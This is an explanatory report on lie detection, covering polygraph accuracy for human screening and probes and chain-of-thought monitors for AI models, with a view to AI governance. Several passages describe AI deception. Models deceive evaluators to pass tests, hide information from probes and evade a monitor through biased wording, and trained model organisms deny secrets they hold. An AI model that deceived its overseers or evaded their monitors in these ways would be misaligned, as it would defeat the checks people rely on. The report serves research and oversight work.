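# Lie detection for AI systems and AI developers: reliability and effects on behaviour

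## What is a lie detector, and what could it be used for in AI governance?

A lie detector is any procedure that outputs a score or a verdict on whether a person or an AI model is lying. The best known is the polygraph, which records heart rate and other bodily processes while an examiner asks questions. Police and security agencies have used it for decades. Researchers have recently built lie detectors for large language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents. Some of these detectors analyse the model's internal computations instead of the text it writes.

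Much of AI governance, the laws, agreements and company practices intended to keep AI development safe, depends on statements that outsiders struggle to check. For example, a company may assure a regulator that its tests found nothing dangerous, or a model may deny that it is pursuing a goal of its own. If a test could distinguish sincere assurances from insincere ones, regulators could use it where they now have to take somebody's word.

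### What counts as a lie

No definition of lying is universally accepted. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), the traditional definition of a lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false, made to another person with the intention that this person believe it.

So whether a statement is a lie depends on what the speaker believes, not on whether it is true. The encyclopedia gives the example of a prisoner in a story by Sartre who tells his interrogators that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He thinks he is misleading them, but the comrade turns out to be there. The prisoner lied, even though what he said was true. The reverse case, an honest mistake, matters more for governance. If a safety lead reports in good faith that a model passed its tests, but the tests were faulty, she is mistaken, not lying, and even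 a perfect lie detector would not flag her report.

Evasion and silence also fall outside the definition. In another of the encyclopedia's cases, John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend that week, and she answers that he has been ill for the past two weeks. This is true, but she had a date with him the night before. Some psychologists, including Paul Ekman, would count deliberate withholding as lying. But a detector scores assertions, and a careful speaker can hide a great deal without asserting anything she believes to be false. Suppose an inspector asks a laboratory director whether the lab has trained a model above a legal size limit, and the director replies that the latest training run was well under it. If an earlier run broke the limit, the reply is still true and contains no lie to detect. The inspector can press for a yes or no, but a director who then declines to answer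 has still not lied.

### When does a model believe something?

With a language model the word "believes" needs a test that somebody can actually run. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, a study from the research organisation FAR.AI, set out to detect what they call knowing falsehoods, and they leave aside deceptive intent and misleading truths. They accept any one of three kinds of evidence that a model believes something:

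- The conversation itself contains clear evidence for it. If a software tool has just reported a failed test and the model tells the user that the test passed, the transcript is enough to settle the matter.
- The model says it reliably once the experimenter removes the pressure to say otherwise and changes as little else as possible.
- The model's training data were such that it could only have learned them well by absorbing the fact.

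A common way to build test sets for lie detectors is to compare a model's answers with and without pressure to lie. In *Did you lie?*, a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) asked a model trivia questions under a neutral prompt and kept only those it answered correctly. They then gave it instructions or motives to lie about the same questions. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) uses labels based on the same principle, where a reply counts as a lie if the model was instructed to deceive and wrongly answers a question it otherwise answers correctly.

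Some lies cannot be identified from the transcript alone. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared two model organisms, which are models that researchers have deliberately trained to have a known fault. Both denied having the same hidden goal, but only one had it, so only that model was lying. Anyone labelling those transcripts has to know how each model was trained.

Researchers disagree most about whether falsehoods told in role-play count as lies. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) told models to adopt personas such as a staunch flat-earther or a medieval physician, then asked them factual questions. They count an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently says as its ordinary assistant self when it has no incentive to lie, because the user hears the same falsehood whatever produced it. On the traditional definition, an actor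 speaking his lines is not lying. Cooney and colleagues add that a role-play prompt may lead a model to sincerely adopt the false belief, in which case it is not lying on their definition either.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), researchers at Google DeepMind, argue for a stricter detection target in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. They see the serious danger as strategic deception, a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in order to achieve some outcome. A model trained to give wrong answers whenever the user is called Alice may only be executing a reflex, much as an opossum plays dead. To tell a reflex from a strategy, a researcher has to vary the situation, including what the audience seems to know, and see whether the behaviour changes with it. Few test sets include such evidence.

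Knowing falsehood is the more workable standard for governance, because an outsider can at least check the labels. However, it doesn't cover a model that has harmful goals but is not aware enough of them to report them, since that model could deny the goals honestly. Cooney and colleagues think it is likely possible to train such a model.

### What the detectors read

Lie detectors for people use bodily responses, behaviour or wording. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review of the evidence that paid particular attention to security screening, explains that a polygraph records changes in several bodily processes and the examiner infers a state of mind from the charts. That inference is the least reliable step, because fear of being judged a liar affects the readings and honest people feel that fear too. Other techniques use facial expression, voice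 quality, general demeanour, brain activity, or what a person says or writes.

Detectors for models draw on a wider range of material. Cooney and colleagues ran four side by side:

- **A chain-of-thought monitor.** Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. A second model reads that reasoning along with the reply and grades its confidence that the first model lied, from 0 to 10.
- **A probe on the reply.** A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations, the numbers its network computes while it processes text. This one learns from examples in which prompts had pushed the model towards honesty or deception, and it averages its score over the words of the reply.
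- **A probe on a follow-up question.** The tester asks "did you lie in the last message?", and the probe scores the activations at the point where the model answers yes or no.
- **Unrelated questions.** After the reply, the tester puts 50 yes-or-no questions on other subjects and records how strongly the model leans towards "yes" on each. A classifier looks for a pattern in the 50 numbers that goes with having just lied.

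Other monitors don't use the written reasoning. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared their probes with models that read only an agent's actions and the results of those actions, because they expect that future models' reasoning may stop being a reliable guide.

A tester can also write the model's answer for it. After asking "Did you respond truthfully?", Hollinsworth and colleagues insert first "Yes." and then "No." as the model's reply and take the difference between the two probe scores. In March 2026, FAR.AI's deception team had still called it an open question in *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* whether lie detectors could work in practice on answers the model did not choose.

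These methods differ in the access they need, which matters a lot if the tester is a regulator. A probe requires the model's internal activations, so an outside auditor depends on the developer to supply them unless the developer has published the model. A monitor needs only text, but the developer may keep the most informative text, the model's reasoning, private. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* varies how much information the detector gets according to the auditor's level of access.

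A probe's score, like a polygraph chart, is indirect evidence of lying. The probe detects whatever separated lies from honest replies in its training examples, which may be something other than dishonesty. Von Klinski and colleagues found that many existing probes track whether the model is following instructions, or how likely its reply was.

### Scores, thresholds and errors

Most detectors produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold at which that score counts as an alarm. Suppose a tester runs a detector on 100 honest statements and 100 lies and gets the following results (the numbers are invented).

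| Score | Honest statements | Lies | Sensitivity if alarms start at this row | False positive rate if alarms start at this row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8–10 | 3 | 50 | 50% | 3% |
| 6–7 | 12 | 30 | 80% | 15% |
| 3–5 | 25 | 15 | 95% | 40% |
| 0–2 | 60 | 5 | 100% | 100% |

Sensitivity, which papers on models often call the true positive rate, is the share of lies that the test flags. The false positive rate is the share of honest statements that the test flags. With the threshold at 8, the detector catches 50 of the 100 lies and wrongly flags 3 honest statements. With the threshold lowered to 6, the same detector catches 30 more lies but also wrongly flags 12 more honest statements. The choice of threshold depends on the tester's tolerance for each kind of mistake.

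AUROC measures how well a detector separates lies from honest statements without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly picked lie scores higher than a randomly picked honest statement, with ties counting half. The table gives 100 × 100 = 10,000 such pairs. If all scores within a row count as equal, the lie scores higher in 8,300 pairs and ties in 1,185, so the AUROC is (8,300 + 592.5) / 10,000, or about 0.89. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1.0. Polygraph researchers call the same quantity the accuracy index.

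How many lies a detector misses in use depends on its threshold, so a regulator cannot work this out from a high AUROC alone. Cooney and colleagues chose a threshold grade of 8 by judgement for the chain-of-thought monitor. For the other three detectors, they moved the threshold until it flagged 1% of a model's replies to ordinary requests. If an audit uses hostile questioning, a threshold tuned on ordinary requests may not give the 1% false positive rate that the tester aimed for.

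### Screening and specific incidents

A specific-incident test examines suspects about one known event, while a screening test is given to everyone in a group with no particular incident in view. In the National Research Council's examples, the specific-incident question "Did you take the file home yesterday?" has a clear answer, but the answer to the screening question "Did you ever reveal classified information to an unauthorized person?" depends on what counts as revealing and who counts as unauthorised. An employee may think she is lying when her answer is correct. Screening job applicants also requires inferring what they will do once hired from what they did in the past.

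Nearly all the research on polygraph accuracy concerns specific incidents, and the Council judged that it does not justify conclusions about screening. Most of the uses people have in mind for lie detection in AI are screening.

The same contrast appears with AI models. Hollinsworth and colleagues tried three follow-up questions on AI agents, some of which had been secretly told to do a second task. The broadest question was whether the agent had taken any actions "misaligned to the user's intent". The narrowest was whether it had taken actions towards a hidden side task. In one set of long episodes, they needed the narrow question because vaguer wording caused false alarms. But a tester can only ask it if she already has some idea of what the agent might be hiding.

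### Uses in AI governance

A company could use lie detectors to screen the staff who handle its models or safety results, much as the CIA and the NSA require all their staff to take polygraph tests.

Inspectors could also use lie detection to check compliance with an international agreement to halt some kinds of AI research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, includes it among 28 verification methods, as a supplement to interviews with high-risk researchers and with officials likely to know of a secret project. Scher grants that research has not shown the polygraph to be reliable for screening, but argues that even a weak signal could prompt further investigation.

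A developer or regulator could question a model before its release and run a lie detector on its answers. FAR.AI's deception team worries that a model could deceive its evaluators, pass their tests, and do harm once in use.

Finally, a developer could build a detector into training. Human raters often cannot spot a model's lies, and FAR.AI's *Avoiding AI Deception* describes using a detector to flag those lies for the raters to consider.

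The more a decision depends on a lie detector, the better the detector has to be. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a weak hope, in which lie detection is one auditing tool among several and a moderate signal is useful, from a strong hope, in which it supports claims such as being at least 95% sure that a model does not believe it has a given goal. Meeting the weak hope is enough for an interview that leads to a closer look at someone's records, but a release decision that relies on a model's denial requires meeting the strong one.

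All four uses share three difficulties. One is that the lies a detector is meant to catch can be rare. The National Research Council presumed that spies were extremely uncommon among the government laboratory staff whom agencies test. When lying about the matter in question is that rare, most of the people a detector flags are honest, even if it is fairly accurate.

Another is deliberate evasion. People can use physical or mental effort to alter every bodily signal that a polygraph measures, and those with the most to hide have the strongest incentive to learn how. Models may also come to hide information from a probe.

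The last is that testing changes behaviour. Staff who believe the polygraph works may be less inclined to break the rules, while managers who trust it too much may relax other safeguards. Training a model with a detector can make it more honest, but the model is still rewarded for any lie that raters like and the detector misses.

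## How accurate are lie detectors on people?

Without instruments, people are bad at detecting lies. They are right about 54% of the time on average, according to research cited in *A comprehensive meta-analysis of the comparison question polygraph test* (Honts, Thurber and Handler, 2021), while guessing would give 50%. Police officers do no better. The polygraph is more accurate, but researchers have argued for more than forty years about by how much. Nearly all of that argument concerns criminal suspects, not the routine staff screening that AI governance would mostly call for.

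### How an examination reaches a verdict

Most forensic examiners use the comparison question test, which goes roughly as follows.

1. The examiner interviews the subject. Some examiners also stage a short demonstration to convince the subject that the machine can catch lies, and there is some evidence that this makes the test more accurate.
2. Sensors record the subject's breathing, sweating, blood pressure and often the blood flow near the skin.
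3. The examiner asks a series of questions, usually including three relevant questions ("Did you take the money from the safe?") and three comparison questions. A comparison question is vaguer, such as "Have you ever taken anything that wasn't yours?", and the examiner expects almost anybody to answer it untruthfully or at least uneasily. In one variant, the examiner simply tells the subject to lie in reply to it.
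4. The examiner scores how strongly the body reacted to the relevant questions compared with the comparison questions, and adds up the scores. Stronger reactions to the relevant questions count as deception, stronger reactions to the comparison questions count as truthfulness, and a total near the middle is inconclusive.

The test is based on the idea that a thief will fear the question about the safe most, while an innocent person will worry more about the vague question. But an innocent person may also fear the question about the safe most, because she may realise that it could send her to prison.

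The concealed information test measures recognition instead of fear. Suppose a thief took a prototype chip from a laboratory and hid it in a gym bag. The examiner asks each suspect where the thief hid the chip and reads out five places, including a gym bag. The thief should react most strongly to the gym bag. An innocent person has no reason to react more to it than to the other four places, so it draws her strongest reaction only one time in five. With five questions of this kind, she has about a 6% chance of reacting most strongly to the right answer on three or more. A tester can therefore estimate the false positive rate beforehand. Nobody can do that for a comparison question test, because nobody knows how many honest people find the relevant questions frightening.

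The concealed information test depends on a fact that only the guilty person and the investigators know. If a newspaper has reported the gym bag, or a detective has mentioned it in an earlier interview, innocent suspects will recognise it too. If the examiner asks about a detail that the thief never noticed, the thief will pass. Honts and colleagues, who favour the comparison question test, argue that real investigations rarely meet these conditions, and that field studies of concealed information tests missed many guilty people. Only Japan uses the test widely, and examiners there give about 5,000 a year, while police investigated more than 817,000 crimes in 2018. An employer that wants to know whether any of its staff have ever leaked anything has no such fact to ask about, so it cannot use the test for screening.

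### What the National Research Council found

The National Research Council examined 194 studies of polygraph accuracy for its 2003 review and kept the 57 that met minimal scientific standards and contained usable numbers. All 57 tested people about specific incidents, and most used mock crimes, in which some volunteers commit a staged offence and then deny it.

The laboratory experiments produced 52 datasets covering 3,099 examinations. Their median accuracy index was 0.86, and the middle half of the results ranged from 0.81 to 0.91. The accuracy index is an AUROC, not the percentage of verdicts that were right, which also depends on the threshold and on what share of the subjects were lying.

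Accuracy varied widely between studies. Among those in which examiners wrongly flagged about 10% of honest subjects, the share of liars caught ranged from 43% to 100%. Small samples (a median of 48 subjects) explain part of this variation. The National Research Council thought other factors contributed too, but had little success identifying them. Concealed information tests had a slightly higher median accuracy score than comparison question tests (0.88 in 13 datasets against 0.85 in 37), but the difference was not statistically significant. Newer studies did not find higher accuracy than older ones.

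Only seven studies of real cases met the Council's standards. They covered 582 examinations and had a median accuracy index of 0.89. Taken at face value, this means the polygraph is as accurate on criminal suspects as on psychology students.

The Council disagreed, pointing to medicine, where diagnostic tests seldom do as well in general use as in their first evaluations, because those evaluations use clear-cut cases and expert technicians. Polygraph experiments are similar. The volunteers know exactly whether they committed the staged theft, they usually committed it just before the test, and they face little consequence if they fail.

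The effect of higher stakes is less clear. A guilty suspect who faces prison may react more strongly to the relevant questions and be easier to catch, but an innocent suspect who fears a false accusation may react just as strongly, which would produce more false alarms. The Council found only one laboratory experiment whose stakes mattered to the subjects outside the experiment, and it was too small to settle the question.

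### Why screening should be harder still

The relevant questions in screening are vague, much like comparison questions, and this similarity weakens the contrast the test depends on. A subject asked "Have you had any unauthorised foreign contacts?" may also be unsure whether a conversation at a conference counts.

There is very little evidence to check this against. The Department of Defense's polygraph institute ran three studies of a screening format called the Test of Espionage and Sabotage, and the only one that met the Council's standards had an accuracy index of 0.90. However, the study's design inflated this figure. Subjects who lied had been told to confess as soon as the examiner confronted them. When an honest subject failed, the examiner questioned her further and could look for an innocent explanation. The researchers dropped some of these subjects from the data, so some false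 alarms were not counted. In a separate mock screening experiment, examiners failed to identify 66% of the guilty subjects.

The one study of real screening covered 769 applicants for security jobs at Atlanta's airport. Examiners asked them about matters such as convictions, bankruptcies and recent marijuana use, and the accuracy index was 0.81. The examiners judged the charts by impression rather than by a standard scoring method, so other examiners might have done better or worse.

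Several of these studies also found that examiners could tell who had lied but not which answer was the lie. This matters if the test is supposed to guide an investigation. If an employee who has sold secrets fails the test and the examiner presses her on the wrong question, she might admit some minor lapse in that area and convince the examiner that there is nothing more to find.

The National Research Council concluded that the polygraph can distinguish lies from truth about specific incidents "at rates well above chance, though well below perfection", and that its accuracy in screening is almost certainly lower. It gave no numerical estimate of either accuracy in real-world use because the evidence was insufficient.

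### The dispute since 2003

The American Polygraph Association, the examiners' professional body, responded with its own survey, *Meta-Analytic Survey of Criterion Accuracy of Validated Polygraph Techniques* (2011). Gougler, Nelson and four colleagues, all officers or members of the association, pooled 38 studies covering 3,723 examinations and estimated accuracy at 85% to 89%, depending on the type of test. Their task was to establish which techniques met the standards that the association would impose on its members from 2012. Those standards required an average accuracy of at least 90% for a test meant as evidence. Two techniques had results far out of line with the others, and the studies behind both came from the techniques' own developers.

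Honts and colleagues gathered a broader set of 138 datasets with 11,053 decisions, and 43% of the datasets were too recent for the Council to have seen. Their overall result is equivalent to an AUROC of 0.91. They found that the test was more accurate in the field than in the laboratory, and more accurate when subjects had more at stake, so they think critics are wrong to dismiss experiments as unrealistic. They left out broad pre-employment screening, so the result does not apply to it. One of the three researchers works for Converus, a company that sells lie detection tests.

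In the meta-analysis, though, the subjects with the most at stake were the subjects of the field studies. Within the laboratory experiments, offering an incentive made no significant difference to accuracy. The meta-analysis therefore cannot separate the effect of real stakes from anything else that raises the accuracy figures in field studies.

Iacono and Ben-Shakhar (2019), in *Current status of forensic lie detection with the comparison question technique*, reviewed the literature published since the Council's report and reached the opposite conclusion. They accept that the test beats chance, but they consider its error rate unknown and the research hardly better than it was in 2003. Undark's *Polygraphs Aren’t Very Accurate. Are There Better Options?* reports separate figures from Iacono, in which the test correctly identifies 75% of guilty people and about 57% of truthful people.

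The two camps disagree most about honest people. Suppose an examiner tests 100 liars and 100 honest people. On the pooled figures from Honts and colleagues, the test would catch 88 of the liars and fail to clear 16 of the honest people. On Iacono's figures, it would catch 75 liars and fail to clear 43 honest people. Honts and colleagues treat their pooled figures with caution because the studies scored charts in different ways.

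### How confessions inflate the figures

To measure a polygraph's accuracy in real cases, researchers have to know who was lying. A confession is often the best available proof. But police interrogate suspects harder after they fail a polygraph, so the test result affects which cases produce a confession and enter the study.

The National Research Council gives an example with 300 guilty suspects, of whom 200 fail the test and 100 pass, so the true sensitivity is 67%. If 30% of those who fail later confess, but only 10% of those who pass do, there will be 60 confessions from the first group and 10 from the second. A researcher who studies only these 70 proven cases will report a sensitivity of 86% (60 out of 70).

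In general, if s is the true sensitivity, f the share of failing liars who confess and p the share of passing liars who confess, then

apparent sensitivity = (s × f) / (s × f + (1 − s) × p)

The two sensitivities agree only if f and p are equal or the test never misses a liar. With a true sensitivity of 80% and the same confession rates as before, the apparent sensitivity is 92%.

In 1991, Iacono extended the argument with a thought experiment involving 800 crimes, each with one guilty and one innocent suspect, and a polygraph no better than a coin toss. The guilty suspect is tested first in half the cases. If the first suspect fails, the police don't test the second. Of the guilty suspects who fail, 20% confess, and no one else does.

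In the 400 cases where the guilty suspect goes first, 200 fail and 40 of those confess. In the other 400, the innocent suspect passes 200 times. The police then test the guilty suspect in those 200 cases, where 100 fail and 20 of those confess. The confessions therefore prove 60 suspects guilty, all of whom failed, and clear 20 innocent suspects whom the police had tested, all of whom passed. A study of the proven cases would find the coin toss right 80 times out of 80.

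Charles Honts and Steven Thurber reply in the American Polygraph Association's *Polygraph & Forensic Credibility Assessment* (2019) that real investigations don't work like this. Police commonly test every suspect, guilty people sometimes confess after passing, and other evidence can settle a case. They also cite a 1996 study by Honts that found the polygraph no more accurate in cases proved by confession than in cases proved by other evidence. They add that no study has found the test to perform at chance.

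These are fair objections to the thought experiment, which is an extreme case, but they weaken the Council's example much less. That example assumes only that liars who fail the test confess more often than liars who pass. Honts and Thurber themselves mention a Defense Department programme in which more than 90% of failed examinations led to relevant admissions. In the polygraph association's own survey, Gougler and colleagues accept that field studies may overestimate accuracy, and the one study they included that relied entirely on confessions had a near-perfect result.

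Both sides also cite wrongful convictions. In a set of 215 exonerations that involved polygraph tests, Honts and Thurber count 44 innocent people who had passed before trial and 23 who had failed. They take this as evidence that the test does better than a coin toss, though about a third of those 67 innocent people failed. Iacono and the psychologist Ben Denkinger looked at 56 people who had taken a polygraph during interrogation and then falsely confessed. According to Undark, the examiner had reached a definite judgement in 36 of these cases and correctly cleared the person in only 8. Neither count gives an error rate, because innocent people who fail a polygraph are more likely to confess or be convicted, so both samples are bound to overrepresent failures.

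The confession problem is real, but nobody knows how large it is. The Council's field figure of 0.89 is best read as an upper estimate of accuracy for tests about specific incidents, and it has little bearing on screening.

### Brain imaging, eye tracking and machine scoring

Newer methods include brain imaging, which researchers use to look for activity that accompanies lying or recognition. Others are eye-tracking tests, such as the one Converus sells, which record what a subject's eyes do while she reads and answers questions on a screen.

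The National Research Council thought in 2003 that brain measurements had good potential in theory, but found no alternative that had outperformed the polygraph. *Lie Detection*, a later review in *Current Directions in Psychological Science*, rates physiological and brain-based methods above judging people by their demeanour, but places every method well below the legal standard of "beyond a reasonable doubt". No independent accuracy figure for brain imaging or eye tracking yet deserves as much weight as the Council's polygraph figure of 0.86, which itself comes from laboratory studies. Some critics doubt lie detection altogether. Kyriakos Kotsoglou, a legal scholar at Northumbria University, told Undark that it is unscientific to assume that thought, behaviour and bodily response run in parallel.

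One of the two kinds of machine scoring keeps the polygraph's sensors but uses software instead of an examiner to read the charts. In the same issue of the American Polygraph Association's journal, Raymond Nelson used a simple learning algorithm to find the best weights for combining the signals from 36 real examinations. The weights were 54% for sweating, 34% for cardiovascular activity and 12% for breathing. Nelson notes that these are close to the weights already in the literature and that the sample was small. The Council had expected computer scoring to bring modest gains at most.

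The other kind of machine scoring uses software to analyse speech, voices or faces instead of physiology, and the evidence for it is worse. Defense News, reporting on the Pentagon's plans in October 2026, put the odds that such software identifies a lie at about 50:50. David Markowitz, who studies deception at Michigan State University, told the outlet that he knows of no reliable cues to deception that a human or a machine could use.

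### The Pentagon's Polygraph Next

The largest current attempt at a better polygraph is Polygraph Next, a programme of the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which vets people who hold or apply for US security clearances. Digital Trends reports that the agency has requested $6.42 million for the programme in fiscal 2027 and plans to spend about $30.3 million through 2031, but has not yet settled the total cost. It is a screening programme, meant for vetting staff and detecting insider threats.

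The agency wants sensors that don't touch the subject, including thermal cameras that pick up changes in blood flow. Machine-learning algorithms would produce scores and "decision aids" for the examiner. The agency expects these sensors to speed up testing and remove inconsistencies in how examiners attach equipment. It has not published any evidence that machine learning overcomes the polygraph's underlying limits.

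For a while the plans looked much broader. Slides that Defense News obtained through a records request describe work since 2019 on software to detect "deceptive speech", including an early model trained on text from Twitter and Reddit. One slide from May 2025 shows a computer-generated interviewer questioning a clearance applicant while language models assess the applicant's emotional state. In July 2026 a Pentagon official was still promoting this kind of analysis.

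The agency then changed its account. In a statement that Defense News reported in early October 2026, it said that active research for an effort it now calls "Modernizing Polygraph" does not include:

- generative AI or large language models
- the coding of emotions from facial movements, or the analysis of micro-expressions
- the analysis of voices

These exclusions remove some of the least supported methods, although the agency will keep monitoring them for later use. The exclusions do not cover machine learning that scores physiological signals, which is the core of what the budget describes. The statement did not address the models that scan spoken and written language for signs of deception, and the agency declined to explain the scope of the renamed project.

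### What a better algorithm could repair

An algorithm could make scoring more consistent, because it would give the same chart the same score every time, whoever the subject was. The National Research Council describes an experiment in which examiners' expectations affected their scoring of ambiguous charts, but not clear ones. Software given only the chart would not have that problem. It could also weigh the signals better than an examiner does, and let an agency set its threshold deliberately.

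But an algorithm can only separate liars from honest people if their bodies respond differently. The National Research Council found that the responses a polygraph measures "are not uniquely related to deception".

An invented example shows how this limits accuracy. Suppose every liar produces a certain pattern of responses, and one honest person in five is frightened enough to produce the same pattern. No scoring rule can tell those people from liars, so an agency that wants to catch every liar has to flag 20% of honest people as well. If a random liar is paired with a random honest person, the liar at best scores higher in 80% of pairs and ties in the other 20%. Ties count as half, so the AUROC cannot exceed 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9, even with more data and a better model.

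An extra sensor helps only if it detects something that distinguishes liars from frightened honest people. A thermal camera that detects stress through blood flow is unlikely to do so, because it is another way to measure stress. The concealed information test works better with the same sensors because innocent people have no reason to react in a particular way to its questions. However, the test requires a secret fact, which no algorithm can supply.

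Scoring software also can't resolve the ambiguity of screening questions. If an employee doesn't know whether a chat with a foreign colleague counts as an unauthorised contact, her chart will reflect that doubt however accurately the software scores it.

Finally, a learning algorithm needs examples from people already known to be lying or telling the truth. The Pentagon official told Defense News in July that the agency's models had learned mainly from laboratory studies with volunteers, who are in a very different situation from an employee who could lose her clearance. Real cases would be more realistic, but if the labels come from confessions, the training data will largely leave out guilty people who passed the polygraph and kept quiet, which are the cases a better detector would most need to learn from.

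## How accurate are lie detectors on AI models?

When researchers instruct a model to lie about trivia, the best detectors catch nearly all the lies and flag few honest answers. Most detectors do much worse on lies that come from a model's training and on kinds of lie missing from the detector's training examples. Monitors that read the model's written reasoning do best on these harder cases, but the tests so far favour them. All these results are less reliable than they look, because researchers often cannot show that a model lied at all.

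### How the main methods work

A probe checks a model's activations for a pattern that correlates with deception. In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research published a probing method that several later studies have tested.

1. The tester takes a simple factual statement and gives it to the model twice, once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to deceive. She leaves off the last few words, so the statement is unfinished.
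2. She records the activations at one layer of the network over the last words that remain. The statement is the same both times, so any difference in the activations comes from the instruction.
3. A standard fitting procedure finds a weight for each activation, so that the deceptive examples get high scores and the honest ones get low scores.
4. To test a new reply, she scores each word and takes the average.
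5. She runs the probe on replies to ordinary requests and sets the threshold at the score that only 1% of them exceed.

If the activations at a word are the numbers h₁ to hₙ, the score for that word is

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b

where the weights w and the constant b come from step 3. The examples are cheap to make, because nobody has to catch a model lying. But they contain no lie that a model chose to tell, only text that follows an instruction to deceive.

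A tester can also ask the model "did you lie?" and measure the probability it gives to "yes". A model that keeps lying will say no, so Cooney and colleagues trained a probe on the activations at the answer. They asked models which country a famous city is in, with instructions to answer honestly, to lie and then confess, or to lie and then deny it. Models that are honest and models that lie and deny it both answer "no", so the probe has to distinguish them by something other than the answer.

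Their chain-of-thought monitor was GPT-5.5 Pro, an OpenAI model. It read each conversation together with the reasoning, but not the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the conversation starts), where it could have read the instruction to lie.

A second model can still judge the conversation when the reasoning is unavailable. The research group EleutherAI built such a judge for Aletheia's Quest, a lie detection contest held in July 2026. The judge was a small model, Qwen 3.5 9B, and the models it checked were at least three times its size. It first answered the user's question without seeing the other model's reply. Next it rewrote that reply as a numbered list of factual claims, leaving out persona and hedging. It then chose between "honest" and "deceptive" twice, with the options reversed the second time to cancel out any preference for one position.

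The judge's method is close to fact-checking. It uses its own knowledge as a stand-in for the suspect's, and it is instructed to call a reply deceptive if even one confident claim is false. An honest mistake would therefore be classed as deception.

### How do researchers know that a model lied?

To measure accuracy, researchers need replies they can confidently label as lies or honest. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers do not yet have enough such replies, because each label is a claim about what the model believes and intends.

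One difficulty is telling deliberate deception from a learned habit. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that learned to summarise loan applications. Its training rewarded it for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality. The model ended up describing the other applicants in more critical language, which the monitor didn't catch. The summaries would look the same whether the model was trying to fool the monitor or had just picked up a habit of writing harshly about applicants of some nationalities.

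Role-play also makes it hard to tell whether a model is lying. MASK, a widely used set of honesty tests, includes a scene in which the model is a secret service agent and the President asks whether some documents are safe. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answered as if it were writing a novel, with the agent snapping to attention before giving the President their word. MASK would label this answer dishonest, but Smith and colleagues doubt that Gemini believed it was in the scene. When they told it to stop role-playing, it almost always went back to describing itself as a Google model.

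A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, and then found it very hard to convince Gemini otherwise. Telling Gemini to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect. If Gemini really believed that it was Qwen, it was being honest when it said so, but the usual labelling method, which compares answers with and without pressure, would count this as a lie.

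These problems affect the test sets that researchers use most. Liars' Bench, a public collection released by Kretschmar and colleagues in 2025, includes a dataset in which the user claims to be building a bioweapon and asks a multiple-choice question. A wrong answer counts as a lie if the model answers correctly when the bioweapon claim is removed. Smith and colleagues tested this on Gemma 3 27B, another Google model. Its replies often gave a wrong letter and then explained that this was a deliberate attempt to disrupt the user's plan, so they may not have been lies. Cooney and colleagues used another model to check the answer key for this dataset, and its results differed from the key on 34% of the replies labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled as honest.

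Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) had similar trouble with the data for *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme. When they had GPT-5 review their labels with full information about each case, about 25% of the labels changed. In the category testing whether a model judges its own earlier messages too kindly, 46% changed.

Wrong labels can make a detector look better or worse than it is. If a fifth of the replies labelled as lies are really honest, a perfect detector will flag only 80% of the replies with that label. But a detector that responds to whatever caused the labelling mistakes will score higher than it should.

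Researchers can avoid some of this by using only cases where the model writes in its reasoning that it intends to deceive. Smith and colleagues think this is sound for current models, but it excludes every lie where the model doesn't write down its intent. Cooney and colleagues point out that proving a test model secretly believes something is itself a form of lie detection, so researchers can test detectors only on lies that some method has already caught. Polygraph studies that rely on confessions have much the same weakness.

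### Lies on instruction

Cooney and colleagues tested prompted lying in 31 open-weight models, which anyone can download, ranging from 2 billion to about a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). They used 64 prompts that encouraged honesty and 64 that used pressure, role-play or a direct order to encourage lying. Half of the lying prompts also told the model to maintain the lie if challenged.

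The study reports balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies flagged and the share of honest replies cleared. A detector that never flags a reply scores 0.5, the same as guessing.

The chain-of-thought monitor scored 0.90 or more on about three quarters of the models, and 0.98 on Kimi K2.6, the most capable of them. It did little better than guessing (0.52 to 0.60) on Llama 3.3 70B and three older Gemma models, which don't write out their reasoning before they answer. The other detectors had median scores of 0.81 to 0.84. The Apollo probe's scores ranged from 0.64 on a small Qwen model to 0.95 on several larger ones.

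All four methods tended to work better on more capable models. This is mildly encouraging, since one might expect them to be better liars. But nobody had told these models to keep their lies out of their reasoning, and more capable models might be better at that.

Small technical choices can change the results a lot. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that their probe caught at least 96% of lies at a 1% false positive rate. Cooney and colleagues could only reproduce this by copying an apparent mistake in the published code, which set the threshold from the scores of individual words instead of whole replies. After they corrected the mistake, the probe caught 73% of the lies in the same role-play test.

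### Lies from training

A model following an order to lie may be quite different from a model whose training has left it with something to hide. Researchers use model organisms to study the second case. Cooney and colleagues looked at seven existing families of these models and found little evidence that most held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. In several families, the developers had checked only that the model behaved as intended.

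Many of these organisms start from Llama 3.3 70B, which also gives unreliable answers about itself. When the researchers asked the unmodified model 22 yes-or-no questions about its goals and training, it falsely confessed on four, including to having a hidden objective. These false confessions make organisms built from it a poor test of lie detection.

The researchers built 13 model organisms of their own from two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models. They wrote a system prompt describing a secret, such as that the user is a woman, and collected conversations in which the model acted on it. They then trained the model on those conversations without the prompt, so that it would keep the secret without being told to. When asked directly about the user's gender, the trained model reasons that it knows the answer, then denies knowing it in its reply.

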